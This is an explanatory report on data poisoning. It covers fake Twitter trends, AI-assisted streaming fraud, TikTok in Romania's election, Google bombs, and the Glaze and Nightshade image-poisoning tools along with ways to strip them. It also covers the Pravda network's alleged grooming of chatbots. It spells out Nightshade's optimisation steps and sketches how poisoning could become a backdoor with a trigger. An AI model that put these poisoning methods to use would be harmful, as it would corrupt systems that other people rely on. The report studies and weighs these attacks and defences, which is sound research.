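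The researchers signed up their own account to one of the free-follower schemes, and it posted and deleted 563 tweets over six months. They then searched a 1 per cent sample of all tweets for slogans that appeared in at least four deleted gibberish tweets, or about 400 on the full site. Between June 2015 and September 2019 they found 19,485 fake slogans and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) confirms that sellers repeatedly reused the same accounts.

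Elmas and colleagues estimate that 94.8 per cent of attacks got the slogan onto Twitter's trending list. This is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because their method would miss an attack that used too few accounts. But the timing leaves little doubt that the attacks caused the trends. A typical fake trend reached the list about five minutes after the tweets, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up nearly half of Turkey's daily top five and about a fifth of the worldwide top ten. In Turkey, the share peaked at 68 per cent four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election.

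Some slogans advertised a café and others were political. One told Syrian refugees to get out, and people argued about it publicly even though the trend was fake. Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged them and later promised to pass the details to the right team, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

This attack manipulated a total very effectively. As far as anyone outside Twitter can tell, the trends list measured recent activity and did not learn which topics belonged together, so the attack could not corrupt any lasting association. The sellers also faked locations to make a slogan look popular across the country. The researchers followed 5,000 accounts for a week, and those that posted from more than one place appeared to have travelled more than 24,000 kilometres on average.

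### Michael Smith's automated listeners

According to Cowen (2026), *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, Michael Smith of North Carolina created thousands of accounts on streaming services from 2017 to 2024 and used software to play songs he owned, most of them made with AI. The services paid him royalties for the plays.

Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that a man ran up to 10,000 streaming accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the accounts played his tracks 80.9 million times in one month of 2023. If all 10,000 accounts ran every day, each played about 270 songs a day, or more than 13 hours of music at three minutes a song.

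The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the department's first criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

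The guilty plea makes this the best-established campaign of the group, but it establishes only that Smith inflated play counts and took the money. He had no reason to care whether the services recommended his songs. The services' recommenders may still have learned something from his accounts, because 10,000 listeners with the same taste look like a strong pattern. But if the accounts played only his songs, the pattern would link those songs only to each other, so it would rarely affect what real people heard. To reach real people, he would have had to make the accounts play popular music too, as Yang and colleagues did with anchor videos.

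### TikTok and Romania's presidential election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. On 6 December the country's constitutional court unanimously annulled the result. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that the court relied partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations, which Romania has since declassified.

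Romania also sent classified documents to the European Commission shortly after the vote. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, later said the documents described massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified by bots. On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its election data, as European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts* reports. On 17 December it opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two subjects of the case: manipulation or automated exploitation of TikTok's recommender, and TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content.

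A fake account that watches and likes a video gives the recommender false evidence about what people enjoy. An influencer paid to praise a candidate may well attract real viewers who like the video, in which case the recommender has learned nothing false. Paying influencers this way can break election law without poisoning the recommender. If fake accounts and paid influencers were both active at once, the public view counts don't show how many views came from each.

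According to Income Magazine's *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks in 2024 that specifically targeted Romanians. From late October of that year, it said, it also removed more than 5,500 pieces of election content for breaking its rules on misinformation, harassment and hate speech. The networks are strong evidence of coordinated accounts, since TikTok had no interest in exaggerating the problem. The 5,500 items are much weaker evidence of manipulation, because an ordinary user can break those rules alone.

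The effect of the accounts is much harder to determine. They may have inflated likes and follower counts, which could make a candidate look popular to anyone who saw his page. They may also have changed the recommender's predictions of who would want to watch him. If thousands of fake accounts watched football clips and then a candidate's videos, a system that learns from shared viewers would start offering his videos to football fans. There is no public evidence that this happened in Romania, and finding out would take TikTok's internal records of why it showed each video to each person. Even those records couldn't show how many viewers changed their vote. A candidate who is gaining support also gets more real views, which makes the accounts' effect harder to isolate.

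Two years later the Commission had still not decided the case. On 8 October 2026 Regnier said that the Commission now had a working arrangement with TikTok and was asking for a lot of evidence. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that he said other European elections could also supply evidence. TikTok could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

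In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender, but it concerned what the system learned from genuine behaviour. The Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing someone videos about sadness, self-harm or body image because they have watched similar ones. Officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

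### Google bombs

A search engine also learns associations from what outsiders publish, and in the 2000s people exploited this with "Google bombs". Google treated the words of a link as a description of the page it led to. If enough websites linked the same phrase to the same page, that page could become the first result for the phrase even if the words appeared nowhere on it. In the best-known example, bloggers in 2003 linked the words "miserable failure" to the official biography of President George W. Bush. Google changed its ranking system in January 2007 to stop most of these pranks.

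The phrase worked much like a trigger. The pranksters chose both the phrase and the result and created the association between them, while other searches were unaffected. But the phrase was public, because the joke needed strangers to search for it.

The bomb also fails the test of adding the pattern to an unrelated request. A search for "miserable failure pancake recipe" would most likely have returned pages about pancakes, because the president's biography didn't match the other words. The bomb was targeted poisoning because it changed the results for one search.

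### The five questions

| Case | Learned associations changed? | Trigger? | Output chosen? | Normal otherwise? | Effect outlasted the fake data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with fake joint visits | Yes | No, but the effect depended on the anchor | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Amazon prank | Probably | No, but the effect depended on the book | Yes | Yes | Unknown, as Amazon deleted the list |
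| Turkish trends | No sign of it | No | Yes | No, fakes filled much of the list | Yes, typically for under two hours |
| Smith's streams | Unknown | No | Yes, royalties | Apparently | Unknown |
| TikTok in Romania | Unknown | None known | Unclear | Apparently | Unknown |
| Google bombs | Yes | Yes, a public one | Yes | Yes | Not once Google had noticed that the links were gone |

Deleting the poison is normally the remedy, but in the attacks on Turkish Twitter trends, the attackers deleted their own tweets and the slogans trended anyway. Fake trends that entered the top ten stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends. Twitter's software had already counted the deleted tweets, though it hadn't learned anything from them. By the time they dropped out of the count, real users or further attacks could be keeping the slogan on the list.

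The experiments on YouTube resemble a backdoor more closely than any of the real campaigns do. A promoted video appears only beside its anchors, so an anchor acts partly as a trigger. The resemblance could be much stronger with personal recommendations. An attacker could use fake joint visits to link his video to an obscure one. The system would behave normally for almost everyone, but it might start recommending the attacker's video to a person who had the obscure video in their history, even among hundreds of unrelated ones.

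The attacker would then need to put the obscure video into a particular person's history, which is already possible. Yang and colleagues describe earlier research in which a malicious web page made a visitor's browser send requests to YouTube, Amazon or Google in the visitor's name, adding false entries to that person's profile. Combining the two methods would give an attacker a complete backdoor. Nobody is known to have tried this, and a fraudster would have little reason to, because if he can already add entries to a victim's history, he can add videos that the site really does associate with his own, without any poisoning.

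## Glaze and Nightshade: artists' tools against image generators

Glaze and Nightshade are programs that make small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns something false. A University of Chicago team including the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng made both for artists who object to AI companies and imitators training on their work. Glaze protects an artist's style from someone who trains a private copy of a model on that artist's pictures, while Nightshade aims to damage the model that the public uses. Unlike spammers and streaming fraudsters, who put false data into a system themselves, artists only publish their altered pictures, which affect a model only if someone else copies them for training.

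Both tools worked in their makers' experiments. Other researchers have since found ways to remove the changes, and there is no confirmed case of either tool damaging a commercial image generator.

### How a generator links words to pictures

An image generator learns from pictures with captions, mostly taken from the web. A program called a feature extractor first reduces each picture x from millions of pixels to a shorter list of numbers, its features, written Φ(x). The generator works with these features, which record things like shapes, textures and style.

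*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) outlines how an image generator is trained. The generator takes a caption and predicts the picture's features. The training program compares the prediction with the picture's actual features, Φ(x), and adjusts the generator's weights to bring the two closer. After training on many pictures captioned "dog", the generator responds to the word by producing features typical of dogs. When a user types a prompt, the generator produces features to match it, and a decoder turns them into a picture.

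An image generator learns from a picture's features. Glaze and Nightshade both depend on the fact that carefully chosen changes to a picture can make those features very different while the picture still looks the same to a person.

### Glaze

To imitate a particular artist, a forger downloads perhaps 20 of the artist's pictures and uses them to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user used this method to copy the style of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away.

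Suppose an artist draws portraits in charcoal. Glaze picks a very different style, such as cubist oil painting, and alters each drawing slightly so that its features move towards that style. The drawings still look like charcoal to people. A model fine-tuned on them links the artist's name with the features of cubist painting, so its imitations of the artist come out in the wrong style.

Shan and colleagues had more than 1,000 artists judge the results, reasoning that no automatic score could measure whether an imitation had captured someone's style. Of those surveyed, 92 per cent thought the changes were small enough not to spoil the art, and 93 per cent rated the protection successful. Many artists already have years of unprotected work online, so the researchers also tried protecting only a quarter of an artist's pictures, and 87 per cent still rated the protection successful.

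Glaze isn't much use against a company training a general model, because one artist's pictures are a tiny part of the data. When its makers adapted it to attack such models, they needed 800 altered pictures to corrupt one concept, about as many as it would take using ordinary pictures with wrong captions.

### Nightshade

Nightshade makes pictures of one thing teach the model about another. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, give the example of turning dogs into cats:

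1. Collect photographs of dogs with captions, and keep captions that are mainly about the dog.
2. Ask an existing image generator for "a photo of a cat", many times over. These pictures, called anchors, show what the generator considers a standard cat.
3. Pair each dog photograph with an anchor, and change the photograph's pixels until its features resemble the cat's, while keeping the change too small for people to notice.
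4. Publish the altered photograph with its honest caption.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Let x be the dog photograph, δ the change to its pixels and a the cat anchor. The program looks for the δ that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(a)‖² + α × max(LPIPS − p, 0)

The first term is the squared distance between the altered photograph's features and the cat's. LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two pictures look to a person, is used here to compare the photograph before and after the change. The limit p was 0.07 in the experiments. Only a change above the limit adds a penalty, whose size depends on α.

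Suppose a picture has only two features, one for how dog-like it is and one for how cat-like. The photograph starts at (1, 0) and the anchor is at (0, 1), so the squared distance is 2. One possible change moves the photograph to (0.2, 0.9) with an LPIPS of 0.06. The squared distance is then 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.05, and there is no penalty. A stronger change moves it to (0, 1), but its LPIPS is 0.10, which is 0.03 over the limit of 0.07. If α is 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.03, or 0.3. The program therefore chooses the first change. The resulting picture still looks like a dog to a person, but its features are mostly those of a cat. The real program made 500 rounds of small adjustments to each picture, which took about a minute and a half on a good graphics card.

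When a company trains a generator on this picture and its caption, the generator's prediction for "dog" moves towards (0.2, 0.9). If enough of these pictures get into the training data, a user who asks for a dog gets a cat.

A small number of poisoned pictures can be enough for two reasons. First, a model may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but few of them concern any one subject. In a popular set of 600 million captioned pictures, Shan and colleagues found "dog" in about 0.1 per cent of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04 per cent. Second, unpoisoned pictures of a subject vary widely, from a cartoon dog to a dog far away on a beach, so they shift the model's weights in somewhat different directions. The poisoned pictures all shift the weights in the same direction because their anchors are standard cats.

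### What the experiments found

Shan and colleagues tested four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures. They targeted 91 kinds of object and 30 art styles.

"Nightshade: Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models" first tests an attack that puts wrong captions on unaltered pictures, such as a cat labelled "dog". Adding 1,000 of these to a model's training data made more than 90 per cent of its pictures for the target word wrong. But the attack is easy to catch, since standard software for checking captions against pictures found 89 per cent of the mislabelled ones.

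Nightshade needed far fewer altered pictures. Fifty made the models go wrong 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and 200 did so more than 84 per cent of the time. An automatic classifier and 185 human participants judged the output. Clean models failed the classifier's test less than 8 per cent of the time. The attack also worked when the researchers used one model to prepare the poison and trained a different model on it, although the success rate sometimes fell as low as 72 per cent.

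Rewording the prompt didn't help much. The damage spread to words with similar meanings, so a model with a poisoned "dog" also had trouble with "puppy" and "husky". The researchers measured how far apart words are in the model's own representation of text, and found these failure rates in Stable Diffusion XL:

| Distance from the poisoned word | Concepts in the group | 100 poisoned pictures | 300 poisoned pictures |
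|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The error rate in the last row is no higher than a clean model's. The poison also spread to concepts that were associated with the target but not similar in meaning. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, even when the prompt didn't mention fantasy, but it didn't affect pictures in Van Gogh's style.

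Poisoning many concepts at once damaged the whole model. After the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse than a generator from 2017, including on prompts they had not targeted. At 500 concepts, its output was close to random noise.

These figures make the attack look easier than it would be against a commercial model. If "dog" is as rare in the 100,000 new pictures as in the big dataset, only about 100 of their captions include it, so 100 poisoned pictures would make up half of the update's "dog" pictures. Similarly, poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each would add 25,000 poisoned pictures to the 100,000 clean ones, a fifth of the total.

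For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean ones, averaging 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to the target. The researchers estimate that the existing models learned each target from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the 2 per cent rule held at that scale, poisoning a new model of the same size would take nearly 20,000 pictures per concept. A large group of artists could produce that many, but they would have to agree on which concept to attack and what to turn it into. Shan and colleagues suggest that the owners of rival characters might coordinate on a shared term such as "mermaid".

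All four models are from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers put the poisoned pictures into the training data themselves. Much of the later research is about whether a company or forger could remove the changes before training on the pictures.

### Removing the protection from Glaze

The first serious challenge to Glaze came in 2023 from a method called IMPRESS. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), by the Glaze team, objected that the method was evaluated with automatic scores instead of human judges, and that it did poorly on living artists whose work the model hadn't already learned.

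Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) took up both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They showed people pairs of imitations of five historical and five contemporary artists, with one imitation in each pair made from protected art and the other from unprotected art. People would prefer the imitation made from protected art about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

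Even when the forger did not try to bypass Glaze, people preferred the imitation from protected art 30 per cent of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply a figure of at most 10 per cent. They think the difference arose because they used an ordinary fine-tuning program with slightly different settings from the Glaze team's.

Hönig and colleagues' best single method, noisy upscaling, raised the typical figure above 40 per cent. The forger adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a program that enlarges and sharpens pictures. The Glaze team had tested a similar method that compressed the picture before upscaling it, and had reported that Glaze survived. Hönig's team found that upscaling exaggerated the marks left by compression. The upscaler's makers had trained it on noisy pictures, however, so it removed the added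 noise cleanly, along with much of Glaze's change. For most of the artists, a forger who tried four methods and kept the best picture each time did as well as with unprotected art.

The judges were online workers rather than artists, because most artists the researchers approached didn't want to help expose weaknesses in these tools. Artists might have spotted faults that the workers missed. But most of an illustrator's customers aren't illustrators, so the workers' opinion matters for the artist's income.

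Glaze 2.0, which came out after the user study, did no better in a follow-up test. The Glaze team then released version 2.1 to resist these attacks, and said that noisy upscaling lowered picture quality. *GLEAN* (2024) describes another removal program, which was trained on pictures protected with version 2.1, and reports promising results. According to the University of Chicago's *Glaze* website, the current version is 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards.

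Hönig and colleagues argue that no update to the tools can solve this problem, because the artist has to act first. Once a protected picture is online, a forger can keep a copy and wait for a better removal method, and the artist can't strengthen the protection on that copy. This argument is hard to refute. Protection may still stop a lazy forger who doesn't bother to remove it, but an artist can't count on it for long.

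Removing the protection has also become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a forger giving the protected picture to an ordinary AI image editor with an instruction such as "Denoise this image". This removed several kinds of protection, including that of Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, and worked better than methods designed for the purpose. Larger and newer editors were more effective. The researchers tried and failed to design protective changes that would survive the method.

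Artists also have no easy way to check whether a particular picture is protected. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six other protection methods to 300 artworks. When every artwork got the same treatment, 18 per cent fell short of a basic standard on one measure of style, as did nearly half of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Choosing a method and strength for each artwork cut the overall failure rate to about 4 per cent. Their program can also warn an artist, before a picture is posted, that nothing is likely to protect it. Strong removal methods defeated most of the protection, so the program would often give this warning if forgers used them.

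### LightShed

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, attacked Nightshade as well as Glaze. Anyone can download Nightshade, so the researchers could make as many poisoned pictures as they liked and compare them with the originals. They used these examples to train a program that recognises the kind of change Nightshade makes. It works in three stages:

1. It suppresses what the picture shows and amplifies any pattern that looks like a protective change.
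2. It uses that pattern to estimate the change, δ, and to decide whether the picture is poisoned.
3. If so, it subtracts the estimate from the picture.

LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of the Nightshade images in its tests and flagged no clean ones. Nightshade's developers had tested several filters themselves, and the two for which they give full results each caught only 47 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean ones. On a dataset of 600 million images, either filter would discard about 60 million clean images and miss about half of the poisoned ones.

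The result applies to the forms of poison that LightShed learned from. A redesigned Nightshade might evade it for a while, but anyone who wanted to defeat the new version could download that version too. Foerster and colleagues say they want to help artists get better tools, and LightShed's project page offers the code only on request and for research. That restriction may delay a small-time forger, but a company that trains image generators has the staff to build its own version of LightShed.

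### Nine million downloads and no known victim

Nightshade's makers recorded 250,000 downloads in its first five days. By mid-2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge.

Downloads are weak evidence of poisoning because they don't show how many people used the tools, how many altered pictures are online or whether any company trained on them. The total also includes Glaze, which does little to a general model. DailyAI explains in its instructions for users that Nightshade works best if the right word appears in the caption or nearby text, so some altered pictures may have no effect even if a company collects them.

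Users would have noticed if a popular generator had begun drawing cats when asked for dogs. Smaller effects would be much harder to detect from outside. A generator may draw hands badly or get an obscure art style wrong for many reasons, and only its developer could compare versions trained with and without the suspect pictures. A developer that caught the problem before release would have little reason to announce it. The lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that Nightshade hasn't caused an obvious failure, but it can't rule out minor damage or money spent on filtering.

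In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's makers say they want "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" so that paying artists for licences becomes a realistic alternative. They say they never aimed to break models. In The Week's *Nightshade*, Zhao compared the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch to stop colleagues stealing it from the office fridge. By that standard, Nightshade could succeed without spoiling any generated images if companies found it cheaper to avoid artists' work than to clean it.

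The Nightshade paper presents detection as a kind of success, because a company that spots a poisoned picture and discards it has done what the artist asked. This argument was fair against the filters of 2023 but is weaker against LightShed, because a company that can repair the picture doesn't need to discard it. Checking every picture still costs money, but nobody has published how much companies spend on it, and there is no public evidence that the expense has led any of them to buy licences.

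### Should artists poison their pictures?

The first argument for these tools is consent. In the Glaze survey, many artists objected less to AI art than to companies taking their work without permission or payment. One said "I would have no problem" if companies asked and paid. The existing ways of refusing are mostly requests that a company can ignore. Cara, a social platform for artists founded by the photographer Zhang Jingna, marks its pages with "NoAI" tags, yet scrapers targeted it three times in August 2026, as Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*. Lawsuits take years, and copyright generally protects particular works, not a style. Artists could keep their work offline, but most of them find customers by showing it online.

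Nightshade is more like a trap on the artist's own property than a cyberattack, which is what some critics have likened it to. The artist doesn't break into anything, and the altered picture does nothing until somebody trains on it. But the trap may harm people who didn't take the picture, because it alters the model for all its users, most of whom had no say in how the company gathered its data. The damage also spreads to related subjects, so an attack on "fantasy art" can spoil results for people who want something else.

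The wider movement to corrupt training data, which includes the Poison Fountain campaign against text crawlers, has met the same objection. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Nightshade is fairly restrained in this respect, because the caption still matches what people see in the picture. Captioning software also tended to describe the altered pictures correctly in the researchers' tests, which should limit the harm to blind people who rely on such descriptions.

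The tools may also harm the artists who use them. Nightshade's makers acknowledge that the changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they show more in clean graphic illustrations than in paintings with rough brushwork. Hönig and colleagues worry more about false security. Because a determined forger can easily remove the protection, an artist who trusts Glaze and posts work he would otherwise have kept offline may be worse off than if the tool had never existed. Scientific American reports that the tools have given some artists peace of mind, though experts warn against relying on them to protect a livelihood.

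In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning counts as resistance, although he accepts that people have often manipulated AI systems successfully. He links to an essay on whether it is a new form of civil disobedience. Artists don't need to settle that question to justify protecting a single portfolio, which is closer to security than to protest. The question matters more for campaigners who hope to change how companies behave, because they need to show that companies have noticed.

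### Is "dog" a trigger?

Four of the five questions have fairly clear answers for Nightshade in the laboratory. Nightshade changed the models' weights, and the attacker chose the output. A model with one poisoned concept behaved normally on most other subjects, but a model with hundreds did not. After Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still worked 84 per cent of the time. All four answers are unknown for commercial generators.

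Although "dog" is an ordinary word, it behaves like a trigger in some ways. It switches on a planted response, and it still does so when added to a different request, a test the "miserable failure" Google bomb would probably have failed. The poisoned model got the animal wrong about 90 per cent of the time whether the prompt asked for a dog in the Amazon rainforest, a blue dog or a dog in the style of Van Gogh.

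But "dog" doesn't meet the third condition of the definition, that the trigger should have no effect on a clean model, because a clean model draws a dog when given the word. Nightshade replaces the meaning of a word that people already use, which makes it targeted poisoning. The attacker doesn't have to return to enter the trigger, because innocent users type it every day. This also makes the damage hard to hide, since a developer who tried a few common prompts would find it.

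The Nightshade paper says that the attack disrupts everyday prompts with "no triggers necessary". It contrasts this with earlier backdoors in image generators, where the attacker added a special pattern to the prompt and also had to interfere with the training process. Nightshade's user can only supply pictures and captions. A secret trigger would also defeat the tool's purpose, since a company has no reason to fear a fault that its customers never encounter.

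An artist's name could come much closer to a real trigger. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts that, before Nightshade existed, the artist Karla Ortiz told the Chicago researchers she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever somebody put her name in a prompt. If a model has already been trained on an artist's work, the name has a learned meaning that the bananas would replace. If the artist is absent from the training data, the name has no learned meaning, and a planted link from it to bananas would satisfy all three conditions. Almost nobody would type the name except people looking for that artist's style. Glaze does something similar on a small scale, but the forger creates the link himself by training his own copy of the model on the altered pictures under the artist's name.

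## Russia's Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network is roughly 150 websites that copy pro-Russian news and propaganda, machine-translate it into dozens of languages and republish it in enormous quantities. Hardly anyone reads them. In early 2025 two American organisations argued that the sites were aimed at AI systems, and one reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Most later tests found much lower rates, except when researchers chose subjects that only Russian-aligned sites had covered. Chatbots do sometimes retrieve the network's pages, but nobody has shown that the network changed what any model had learned.

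### A publisher with almost no readers

VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024, when it knew of five sites aimed at Europe. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, described a much larger operation in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). It counted 97 distinct sites at 182 web addresses. Most were for particular countries, but some were about NATO or Emmanuel Macron, and one was in Basque. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites covering 49 countries.

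The sites publish only material that software copies from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram. The software often puts the same article on many sites. The translation is poor. For example, an article on the Taiwan site spelled the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", which follows the Russian spelling.

The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the average up to 97 sites and a full year. One site, in Serbian, supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the estimate would fall to about 2 million. The sample also left out the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites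 combined. Counting that site separately raises the estimate to about 4.4 million. NewsGuard and others have since given 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, although the count was made in early 2025.

Another popular figure, an average of 18,000 articles for each false claim, is probably a misunderstanding. CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes it to NewsGuard. NewsGuard had identified 207 false claims, and 207 times 18,000 is about 3.7 million, roughly the network's yearly output, so somebody seems to have divided that whole output by the number of claims. But much of the output is ordinary news. Of 100 articles that the American Sunlight Project took from the US site on 30 January 2025, 20 were about an air accident in Washington the day before.

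The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its 12 working accounts on X had an average of 24 followers each, and they all followed one another.

### Was it built for chatbots?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites' most likely audience was software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass publishing meant to make large language models (LLMs) repeat a narrative. The sites don't seem designed for people, since they have no search function and their pages sometimes fail to scroll, but they use standard techniques for ranking well in search engines. The group dated the network's start to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

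The network's launch date is the weakest part of this argument. NewsGuard puts the launch in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, traces the network back to 2014 by including older sites about Crimea and Ukraine. If either date is right, the owners can't have started the network because of chatbots, though they may have adopted a new purpose later.

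The other facts also have more than one explanation, as the American Sunlight Project accepts. The owners may want to saturate the web so that people come across the material in search results or quoted elsewhere. They may want the same claim to appear in many places because people are more likely to believe something they have seen several times. New web addresses can also help RT's articles get around restrictions on RT itself. Or the sites may simply be poorly made, since copying and translating text by machine costs very little, and a contractor who has to show a client large numbers may not care whether anyone reads the result.

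Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) were less cautious, writing in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that NewsGuard had "confirmed" a deliberate effort to infiltrate the data that chatbots retrieve. They quoted John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Moscow and works as a propagandist there, telling a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* quotes more of the talk, in which he complained that Western media had given AI models a bias and said "We need to train it from the Russian perspective". Dougan's remarks show what he hoped to do, but they aren't evidence of what the people running the Pravda sites intended.

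Leaked documents from another Russian operation provide stronger evidence of intent. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 internal files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian, the files set out plans for websites that would draw search traffic and influence chatbots. One plan, for Germany, called for about 200,000 pages. Another called for imitations of Wikipedia in Armenia, and the agency put at least three online before the hosting company blocked them.

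Some of these files are proposals, and Russian contractors have a record of exaggerating their influence to justify their budgets. Still, the files are strong evidence that people working for the Kremlin want to influence chatbots. The Pravda network may well exist for this purpose, but this is unproven. Since early 2025, its owners could also have read in the Western press that their sites were useful for influencing chatbots.

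### What the auditors asked

The claim spread widely, and by May 2025 Australia's public broadcaster was warning that a Pravda site had tried to "poison" chatbots before the federal election (UTS, 2025). The UTS article, from the University of Technology Sydney, asks whether this was a moral panic. The answer depends largely on an audit that NewsGuard published in March 2025.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 per cent of their answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear answer in the rest. NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the results, since it launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations alongside the audit. The figures may still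 be accurate, but outsiders had no full list of questions or scoring rules with which to check them.

The audit also lacks a baseline. Lawfare reports that in an earlier NewsGuard audit, from mid-2024, chatbots repeated false stories from another Russian operation 31.75 per cent of the time. The two audits used different stories, so they can't be compared exactly, but the results don't suggest that the Pravda network's expansion between them made chatbots more likely to repeat false stories.

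*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) investigates why chatbots repeat such claims. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard's audit. Three covered well-known claims that the press had often debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five concerned details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

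Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation, but ten gave it undeserved credibility by presenting it as one side of conflicting reports.

The largest audit is *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, by the Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2026). They published the research in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software wrote questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), an account for general readers, they say they put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers to questions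 based on propaganda agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. When the models gave the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

No model did best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version of events, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. Some models cited Pravda sites, though far less often than they cited reliable news outlets.

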